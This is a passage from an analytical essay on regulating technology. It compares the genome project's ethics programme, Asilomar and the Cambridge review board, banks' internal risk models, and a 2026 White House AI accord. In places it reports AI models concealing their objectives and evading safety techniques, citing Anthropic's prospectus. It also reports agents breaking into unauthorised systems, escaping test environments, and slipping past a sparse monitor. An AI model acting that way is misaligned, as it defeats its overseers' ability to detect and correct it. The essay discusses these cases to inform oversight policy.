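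The money created an academic field. Grant-holders studied how clinics should offer tests for cystic fibrosis and how patients understood genetic risk. In the 1990s, advisers connected with the programme recommended that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse cover. Congress banned that practice and genetic discrimination by employers in 2008, but the law doesn't cover life insurance.

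Critics objected that ELSI researchers could study decisions but had no power over them. In 1992 a US House committee concluded that the programme had no adequate way to turn its findings into policy, and called for an independent body. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in 1996 after disputes about its independence. In *The Clone Age* (1999), she recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. Watson was known for provocative remarks and may not have meant it, but the working group could not have stopped a sequencing project.

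It is unclear whether research on the consequences of reading the genome should have been able to prevent misuse of the results. Insurers and employers were likely to misuse them, rather than the scientists who read the genome, and the National Institutes of Health had no authority over insurers or employers. An AI developer, by contrast, often both trains a model and decides who may use it, so research on consequences could influence the developer's own decisions if someone had the power to act on the findings.

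AI funding lacks a fixed share like ELSI's. The ethics budget grew with the science budget, and ethicists did not have to compete against geneticists for each dollar. The UK's £4 million for systemic research is about 15% of the Alignment Project's first round, but that project is itself safety research, while ELSI's 5% was a share of the whole science budget. The closest equivalent in AI would be a share of what developers spend on building models. According to longform.social, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Five per cent of that would be $3.25 billion, more than the planned cost of the entire genome project, before adjusting for inflation.

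### Whether mystery attracts investors

Customers who know little about AI are somewhat more eager to use it, partly because it seems magical to them, and some critics suspect the same is true of investors. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talk of existential risk did Anthropic little harm for five years and set it apart as the safety-conscious company. Anthropic also listed interpretability among the uses of the $65 billion it raised, alongside other safety research, product growth and computing power. But it also announced that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, which gave investors a much more obvious reason to invest.

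Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Goodfire depends on models being opaque, but its backers invested because they were betting that somebody could make models less opaque, not because the opacity itself attracted them.

The best-known document on the subject is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its main statements about opacity. Eighteen months after Amodei bet on an "MRI for AI", his company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It added that the models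 write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also warns that models may do autonomous work faster than human reviewers can monitor it.

These statements have an ordinary legal explanation. American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement is false about something important or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a Claude model concealed a flaw from Anthropic's tests and caused a costly accident, and the share price halved, investors might claim that Anthropic had hidden how poorly it could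 measure its models. Anthropic's lawyers could then point to the warning, without which the investors would have a much stronger case.

A company can be sued for leaving out a warning that would have taken only a few lines to add. American courts have also held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. This gave Anthropic a reason to disclose its models' break-ins, as Mills reports it did.

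The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of marketing for the same reason. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills gives 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't thought to pose an existential risk. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

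In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine, and was written to sound as much as possible like that of a normal business. This suggests that Anthropic did not think mystery would sell shares. The founders' letter in the same filing is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks will appeal to investors, because no law dictates its tone. In the passage Ortutay quotes, the founders present the company as "deeply values-driven" and committed to avoiding AI's dangers. They are selling trustworthiness, which those dangers make valuable.

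Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats unpredictability as a drawback, describing models going rogue as an operational risk that could bring legal liability and tighter regulation. This is one analyst's opinion, but it fits the simpler explanation that investors pay for what the models can do and put up with not understanding them.

A prospectus also does little for anyone who isn't buying shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about risks to everyone else. According to the cover page, no regulator has judged whether the document, including its warnings, is accurate. Still, the warnings protect Anthropic mainly from its shareholders, and someone injured by a model might use them to show that the company knew of the danger.

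### Who gains from interpretability money

Funding for interpretability research could weaken insiders' advantage by making models easier for others to check. It could also strengthen that advantage if it pays for work that only insiders can do and takes money away from auditing, enforcement and social research. In the delegation model, the outcome depends on who can use the results.

Interpretability research can move a decision to the developer or leave it with the regulator, depending on who can use the research. Suppose the regulator loses 0.083 on average by deciding alone. If it hands the decision to a developer with a bias of 0.2, it loses 0.04 from the bias and, say, another 0.06 from the developer's own uncertainty. The total loss of 0.10 exceeds 0.083, so the regulator should keep the decision. Now suppose the research cuts the loss from the developer's uncertainty to 0.02. If only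 the developer can use the research, the regulator loses 0.06 by handing over the decision, so it should defer. If the regulator can use the research equally well, it loses only 0.02 by deciding alone, so it should keep the decision.

By this standard, the record is mixed. The explainable AI programme paid outsiders to study systems they could often build themselves. AI Forge promises universities access to advanced models, which would help outsiders a great deal if it included the weights, but much less if they could only send the models questions. Research by developers' own teams mainly adds to what insiders know, unless the teams publish their methods or release tools.

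The charge that interpretability takes money from other work is harder to support. OpenAI is unlikely to have given its £5.6 million to a consumer regulator instead, and DARPA cannot spend its budget on enforcing lending law. The charge is more plausible when a single institution, such as the UK AI Security Institute or a foundation, has to choose what to fund. Even then, a large grant for alignment and a small one for social research don't show that the first reduced the second.

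Funders and developers could settle much of this by publishing the following data:

| Spending data | Would suggest that outsiders gain | Would suggest that insiders gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model access for each grant | Grant-holders can study closed models' weights, or methods work without them | Methods need weights that only developers hold |
| Who proposed and approved the topics | Regulators, academics and affected groups had a say | Developers had a say and these groups did not |
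| Yearly budgets for auditing, enforcement and social research at the same funder | They hold steady or rise as interpretability grows | They fall as interpretability grows |
| Where funded researchers work five years later | Many work for regulators, auditors or universities | Most work for developers |
| Developers' interpretability spending, in staff and computing power, and the share of results they publish | Much of the work becomes public | Most of it stays inside |

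The budget comparison would need care, because an institution might cut enforcement for political reasons unrelated to interpretability. It would help to see how a funder's own spending changed after it received money earmarked for one kind of work. If the UK institute's own spending on social research stayed level after OpenAI's contribution, the contribution probably added to the total, but if the institute moved its own money into alignment to match it, social researchers lost funding. The institute could publish those figures without any developer's permission.

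## How scientists and firms keep the right to regulate themselves

The genome project's ethicists could study what geneticists did but could not stop it. Biologists had earlier kept control of recombinant DNA, a technique that looked far more dangerous, after admitting in public that they did not know how risky it was. AI researchers still invoke the meeting at Asilomar where the biologists worked out the rules. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, drew up its *Asilomar AI Principles* at the same conference centre.

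### The pause and the meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that they could add a gene to a small ring of bacterial DNA, put the ring into the bacterium *E. coli*, and let the bacterium copy it. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, a strain given a toxin gene or DNA from a tumour-causing virus might spread if it escaped the lab. No one had any data on how likely this was.

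In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, to consider guidelines. Researchers seem to have observed the pause.

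About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end. On the third evening the lawyers explained that an injured technician could sue, which seems to have focused the participants' attention. Berg warned that if the recommendations looked self-serving, somebody else would impose standards. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone endorsed it the next day.

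The statement let most experiments resume, with precautions that rose with the estimated hazard. Physical precautions included sealed cabinets and laboratories kept at low air pressure so that air leaks in, not out. Biological precautions relied on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The NIH's advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended, and the guidelines it shaped came out in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could pass on the added DNA outside the laboratory. Ten millilitres of dense culture hold about ten billion bacteria, so a spill of that size might release a hundred that could pass on the DNA, which is why the guidelines combined weak bacteria with physical barriers. The guidelines also banned some experiments.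 A researcher who broke the rules could lose NIH funding, but a company that took no NIH money had no duty to follow them.

### What the containment question left out

The organisers had decided in advance that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of people. It also did not address who should profit from the technique. The one remaining problem was how to keep altered organisms inside a laboratory.

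This choice largely settled who counted as an expert. People who handle bacteria every day know a lot about keeping them in a flask, so a regulator had good reason to defer to them on containment. They had no such advantage in deciding whether anyone should own an altered organism. Even on containment their knowledge had gaps, because whether an escaped bacterium would make people ill depends on how it competes in the gut and passes between hosts. Specialists in infectious disease understood that better than most molecular biologists, and few of those specialists were at Asilomar.

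Berg later defended the narrow agenda by saying that there was little time and that the wider questions were premature. This was a sensible way to run a meeting that had four days to end a pause, but the excluded questions did not then go to anyone else.

Biological weapons turned out to be an urgent problem. The treaty banning them came into force a month after Asilomar, while the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, was building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. Stricter laboratory rules in California would hardly have prevented that, but anyone who relied on the Asilomar statement for an account of the dangers would have overlooked a state that was deliberately trying to create them.

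Some of the people who defined the problem stood to gain financially from the research resuming, and their definition gave nobody a reason to ask about that. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause and before the conference. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued guidelines that did not bind companies. These interests mattered even if both men were sincere about safety.

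### The critics and the safety record

Within months of the meeting, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had both imposed the pause and lifted it. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private." Calling it private was a little unfair, because 16 journalists attended, but they could only watch.

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the most detailed critical account, the historian Susan Wright argues that biologists defined the hazard so that they could solve it themselves, and that the NIH later loosened its rules as much because of pressure from scientific and commercial competition as because of evidence. Much of her case concerns a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease agreed that anyone was unlikely to turn *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain used in laboratories, into an epidemic germ. Some thought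 other dangers were unresolved, such as K-12 passing its new genes to hardier gut bacteria. Biologists then cited the meeting to Congress as if it had settled the matter. Congress was considering several bills to regulate the research, including in companies, and passed none.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, focuses more on what happened after organisms left the laboratory. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), she, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the Asilomar consensus had little to offer once companies wanted to plant altered crops in open fields. In 1983, for example, an NIH committee whose expertise was containment approved the first American field test, a plan to release altered bacteria on potatoes to reduce frost damage. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because the NIH had not properly assessed its effects on the environment.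 The spraying took place in 1987.

Hurlbut's essay *Remembering the Future* (2015) is about the lesson people took from Asilomar. According to that lesson, scientists see a danger first and decide what kind of danger it is, and the law always follows late. Legislators who accept this will wait for researchers to define the question. Hurlbut criticizes how the meeting is remembered more than the meeting itself, so showing that the participants behaved responsibly does not rebut his criticism.

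Defenders can point out that in half a century of recombinant DNA experiments, nobody has traced an epidemic to the bacteria that laboratories used. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Tiny doses of the virus itself infect mice, but the bacteria carrying its DNA almost never did. This was a proper test, because a bad result would have embarrassed the people running it. The timing gives Wright's argument slight support, since the NIH adopted its first big relaxation of the rules in December 1978 and the main papers didn't appear until March 1979, though the agency's own staff presumably knew the results earlier.

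The record therefore supports loosening the containment rules, but it doesn't show that biologists should have been the ones to write them. A stricter regulator learning from the same experiments could also have relaxed its rules, perhaps a few years later.

In February 2025 about 300 people marked the anniversary at Asilomar with a meeting called *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The agenda included biological weapons and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory, an implicit criticism of the original meeting. The organisers invited ethicists and social scientists along with biologists. Participants published a series of "entreaties" that individuals could support or not, rather than a single statement for everyone to endorse.

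Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that Asilomar had worked because publicly funded scientists acted early and in the open, and that once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Company scientists dominate the training of advanced AI models, so by Berg's reasoning Asilomar is a poor precedent for letting AI developers regulate themselves.

### The Cambridge board

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was hostile to the plan. Among Harvard's own biologists, Mark Ptashne wanted the laboratory, while George Wald, a Nobel laureate, and Ruth Hubbard opposed it. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to such work in the city, later extended, and the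 city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on the work.

None of the board's eight members did research with recombinant DNA. Daniel Hayes, the chairman, was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The others included a nun who worked as a hospital administrator, a physician, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University who later told the story in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). They met for about four months and spent roughly a hundred hours on the subject.

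At first the board members could not follow much of what they heard, so they made the scientists explain it again. They visited laboratories and questioned supporters and opponents separately. They also held a long mock trial in which scientists from each side questioned the other while the board sat as a jury. Laypeople can notice when an expert avoids a question, and can ask who would know if a safeguard had failed, even if they can't work out from first principles whether K-12 would survive in the gut. On most points the two sides disagreed less about facts than about how much unproven risk the city should accept.

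In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. P3 experiments would have to use bacteria weakened to at least the middle level of biological containment. Laboratories would have to check that their strains were pure and test which antibiotics would kill them. A city biohazards committee would oversee the work. In February the council made the recommendations law for everyone in Cambridge, including companies. The board wrote that such decisions should not be made "within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

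Both sides could accept the decision partly because Harvard got its laboratory and the critics got rules stricter and broader than the NIH's. The procedure probably mattered as much. Both sides had put their case to people with nothing to gain either way, and had watched them work to understand it. Harvard could not easily call the board ignorant after spending months teaching it, and Wald's side could not easily say that Harvard controlled the board when it had added conditions Harvard hadn't asked for.

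Biologists had warned that a local law would drive research away, and some work did move. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because the NIH required the highest containment level for it and Cambridge banned work at that level. Yet Biogen, which Gilbert helped found, opened in Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This was mostly because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were there, but the law evidently did not prevent it, and companies there at least knew the rules.

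The board's task was also limited. The city had asked it only whether the research would endanger public health, so it worked on the containment problem that Asilomar had defined and did not consider weapons or patents. Still, it showed that outsiders could answer the containment question too. Citizens could similarly review AI models, or software that identifies suspects from mixed DNA samples, but they would need access to experts and evidence comparable to the board's.

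### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI models. Five represented AI developers: Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). The sixth, Jensen Huang, runs the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

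The companies drafted much of the accord. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support and, with administration officials, helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon sent their leaders to the White House lunch but did not sign, although both had signed voluntary commitments under President Biden in 2023.

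webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises. The last column below lists what the wording leaves open.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it can still decide for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack other systems | Which test results are bad enough to delay a release |
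| Internal team | To check that the controls work "as intended" and that someone fixes any problems | What the controls are intended to do |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body make the same check | Which body to hire, and how much to show it |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | Whether anyone outside the company reads the reports |

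Suppose a company's monitoring system reviews one agent run in every thousand. An outside auditor could truthfully confirm that the system works as intended, and the company would have kept its promise, but an agent that broke into a government website once would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught. The NIH guidelines, though incomplete, gave a figure for how many bacteria might survive and listed forbidden experiments, while the accord has nothing similar. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects mainly that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

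The layers are still worth having, because earlier cases of companies and institutes investigating themselves suggest that an outside evaluator can improve an internal inquiry just by asking for the files. A company that has publicly said it will hire an outside evaluator will find it harder to refuse.

### Penalties and the oversight committee

The accord sets no penalties or timetable. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" and that they themselves would be at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

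Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they can't see each other's logs. OpenAI took weeks to discover that its own agent had broken into an Australian health portal, and a competitor would have had no way to find out sooner. Existing law may have more force than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has done with privacy policies, so a company that advertised outside audits and never held any would run some legal risk, though one that held weak audits probably would not.

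Trump also said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no budget and no statutory authority. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and many other groups, from infrastructure operators to religious organisations.

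Ferguson had already used his own legal powers to open an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped from their test environments, and Stan expected formal demands for information within weeks. The investigation could produce evidence that the accord does not require anyone to hand over. It also targets one of the few experienced outside evaluators just as six companies have promised to use outside evaluators. Other evaluators may hesitate to run risky tests if they think they will be held responsible for the results.

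The White House's AI task force, which appears to be the same body, adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has 120 days, which would take it to about mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: to cybersecurity and infrastructure, from biology and other dual-use research, and to "model control and accountability". This list is wider than the one at Asilomar because it covers weapons and who is accountable for a model's actions. It is unclear whether the report will lead to rules, but the accord itself says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law, as some developers have urged.

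KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report from San Francisco's Tech Week, describes investors and founders, the people with most to lose from regulation, as elated. It concludes that the country was further from governing AI than a few years earlier. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and signed another in December 2025 to curb the states' power to regulate AI.

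### Was opacity the reason?

The accord's argument is about responsibility and trust. Under it, each company should develop "its own technology safely" and in a way that builds confidence among customers and the public. The published remarks do not show the companies telling the president that only they could understand their models, a claim that would have fit the pattern of nuclear power. Huang said that innovation and safety did not conflict. Amodei, who wanted the industry to slow down, came closest to admitting ignorance when he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", but he was talking about policy.

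Trump's reasons concerned growth and China. Rugaber and colleagues quote his promise never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and describe his view that the race with China would have a winner and a loser. Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said President Xi would "take every data center that we don't want", and that America could lose its lead only if it was stupid enough to force companies abroad. The biologists who lobbied Congress in 1977 had made much the same argument about their laboratories.

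Opacity did play an indirect part. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Agents had broken into systems that nobody had told them to attack, which was frightening partly because the agents' makers had not predicted it. So the difficulty of understanding the models helped create the demand for oversight. That difficulty may also have made the companies seem the natural choice to draft the terms, since they held the logs and knew what an audit could examine. That is an inference, and what was said privately at the state dinner or the lunch could strengthen or refute it.

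If interpretability researchers could explain every output of every model, and the government could use their tools as easily as the companies, the argument that only developers know enough to judge their models would fail. Trump's argument would be unaffected, because China would still want the data centres and rules would still cost money. Critics would therefore have a better chance of changing his policy by disputing those costs, for instance with the example of Cambridge, than by proving that outsiders can understand the models.

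## How regulators come to rely on a firm's own measurements

The White House accord leaves each AI developer to decide which test results are bad enough to delay a release. Bank regulators have let large banks measure their own risk since the 1990s, but under binding rules and with supervisors checking the methods. Borrowers repay or default, and trades make or lose money, so economists have been able to compare the risks banks reported with what happened.

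### From fixed weights to internal models

A bank with 100 million in assets and 92 million in debts has 8 million in capital, which is the most it can lose before its depositors and other lenders start to lose money too. Owners usually prefer a bank to have little capital because less capital can mean a higher return on their investment. But taxpayers often pay when a bank fails, so regulators set a minimum.

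In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from leading economies, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital, known as Basel I. It gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 1 million added 1 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the bank needed capital worth 8% of that, or 80,000. The weight was the same whether the company was secure or struggling, so a bank could earn more interest, with no extra capital, by lending to a struggling one.

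Fixed rules worked even less well for trading. Suppose a bank owns a bond and also a contract that gains value when the bond loses it. The two largely cancel out, but a rule that charges for each separately counts two risks, and a large bank has many thousands of such positions. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for trading risk. Banks objected that it was cruder than the models they already used, and in 1996 the committee let them use those models instead. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) explains that regulators accept such arrangements because a large bank's business is so complex that outsiders cannot observe its true risks at a reasonable cost.

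Basel II extended the idea to loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany from 2007. A bank could keep the fixed weights, now called the standard approach, or apply to use internal models, which produced its own statistical estimates of risk. In the simpler version of the internal-model approach, the bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a formula from the Basel Committee turned that into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

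Supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, get their approval, and check the model against actual defaults every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. The committee also gave banks a small reward for taking part by setting the formula so that banks using internal models would need slightly less capital on average.

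The banks were right that fixed weights were crude and that they knew more about their own loans, but that did not mean they would report the risk accurately when a higher estimate cost them money.

### How far banks underestimated their risk

Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to use internal models. These were mostly the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a bank's risk estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some of its loans but not for others. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

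| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Standard approach (estimate doesn't affect capital) | Internal model (estimate sets capital) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate saved them capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the formula had used actual default rates. The gap was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. For an unsecured loan of €1 million to one of these borrowers, the formula gives a capital requirement of about €19,000 with the banks' estimates and €61,000 with actual default rates.

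The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies, so the study also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one using an approved model and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year. The bank with the approved model, whose required capital depended on this estimate, put the chance 22% to 29% lower than the other bank did.

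American data allow a similar comparison. In a syndicated loan, several banks each lend part of the money to one borrower. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used confidential reports from 15 very large banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same loan. The difference reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

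Banks report the risk of their trading as a number called value-at-risk. If a bank's daily value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed them 0.63 times a quarter on average. Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from some of the largest banks in the United States, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The banks had overestimated their risk in calm years and badly underestimated it in the financial crisis, when regulators most needed to know it.

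### Incentives or honest mistakes

Bad luck could explain much of the jump in trading losses during the financial crisis, since nearly everyone's models did badly, but it is a weaker explanation for which banks did worst. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower than usual, its losses exceeded its value-at-risk 1.17 more times in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues also found that reported risk rose less after turbulent markets at banks that were short of capital, which suggests that these banks used their freedom to choose how much volatility to assume.

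The penalty for losses that exceeded a bank's reported value-at-risk was small enough to make underreporting worthwhile. The basic capital requirement was three times the bank's ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier rose, to a maximum of four, if losses exceeded the bank's daily figure five or more times in a year. A bank with a true ten-day figure of 100 million needed 300 million in capital. If it reported 80 million, it needed only 240 million, and even the maximum penalty would later raise that to only 320 million. A bank desperate for capital might accept the risk of a higher requirement later in exchange for a lower one now. Regulators could also demand a better model, but only after the bank had benefited from the lower requirement for months.

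The interest rates on the German loans count against the best innocent explanation for the results, a version of the winner's curse. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the bank with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win. The recorded risk estimates would then be too low even if every bank had been sincere. But an over-optimistic bank should also charge too little interest, and these banks charged more on the loans they reported as safer. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the defaults, because Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayment patterns and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

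Plosser and Santos found the same link when they compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because banks with little capital are less cautious by nature. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks seem to have left out information they had. The bias was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

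Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because two studies drew opposite predictions from the Basel formula and each found what it predicted. Under the formula, a bank can greatly reduce its required capital by slightly lowering a safe borrower's estimated probability of default, but it must lower a risky borrower's estimate more to get the same reduction. Behn and colleagues therefore predicted that banks would understate this probability most for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos predicted a larger bias for risky ones. Differences in data and measurement may explain the conflict, but neither result gives much support to a theory that can account for both.

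Studies using other methods also point to the incentive explanation, so it doesn't rest on that detail. According to *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, banks reported lower risk on their loans when they faced more risk in trading, especially if they were close to the regulatory minimum. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods for measuring market risk.

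None of this required fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege any. A supervisor would have noticed if a company's estimated default risk had fallen suddenly when its loan moved to the new system, but they found no such fall. The error was concentrated in new loans, and it was hard to detect in any one model. Suppose a model covers 200 borrowers and predicts that 1.8% will default, when the true rate is 2.6%. The supervisor expects three or four defaults and sees about five. Even if the model were right, there would be five or more defaults nearly three times in ten. With 50,000 borrowers, the supervisor would expect 900 defaults and see 1,300. The economists had the combined data, but supervisors assessed models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

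Behn and colleagues therefore can't say whether the banks had captured their supervisors or the supervisors were merely naive. They also doubt that models written by supervisors would have worked much better, because banks would have adapted their lending to those models too.

### JPMorgan's new model

Mistakes and incentives can also combine to distort a firm's measurements. In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office were building a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The position's risk pushed the whole bank over its internal value-at-risk limit of $125 million. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new model, and the office's reported value-at-risk fell almost immediately from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced the position. The position eventually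 lost about $6.2 billion.

The bank's own inquiry later found that staff had run the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula also mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum, so the error made markets look half as volatile as they were. The error was apparently unintentional, but the office wanted a lower number and had pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry. If the error had doubled the number instead, somebody would probably have looked for it within days.

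On 10 May the bank went back to its 2011 method, and the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* points out that the footnote describing the figure had the same wording in both announcements, so investors could not have learned from it that the method had changed. About 65 federal examiners worked inside the bank at the time, and a Senate investigation later faulted their agency for not questioning the new model.

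### Mortgage securities and the gap between specialists

Banks and rating agencies also misjudged risk in ways that can be explained without assuming much bad faith. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied one such case in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011). Before 2007, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in slices. Holders of the lowest slices took the first losses. Other banks then bought the lower slices of many bundles, combined them into a new bundle called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and sliced that too.

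Separate groups of specialists evaluated the two products. The mortgage specialists had long experience and traditionally worried a good deal about borrowers who repaid early. The CDO specialists used models first developed for bundles of company debt, where the main question was how likely the companies were to default together. When CDOs began to include mortgage slices, the CDO specialists started from the mortgage specialists' ratings. Each group did its usual job, but neither was responsible for asking what would happen to all the slices if house prices fell across the whole country.

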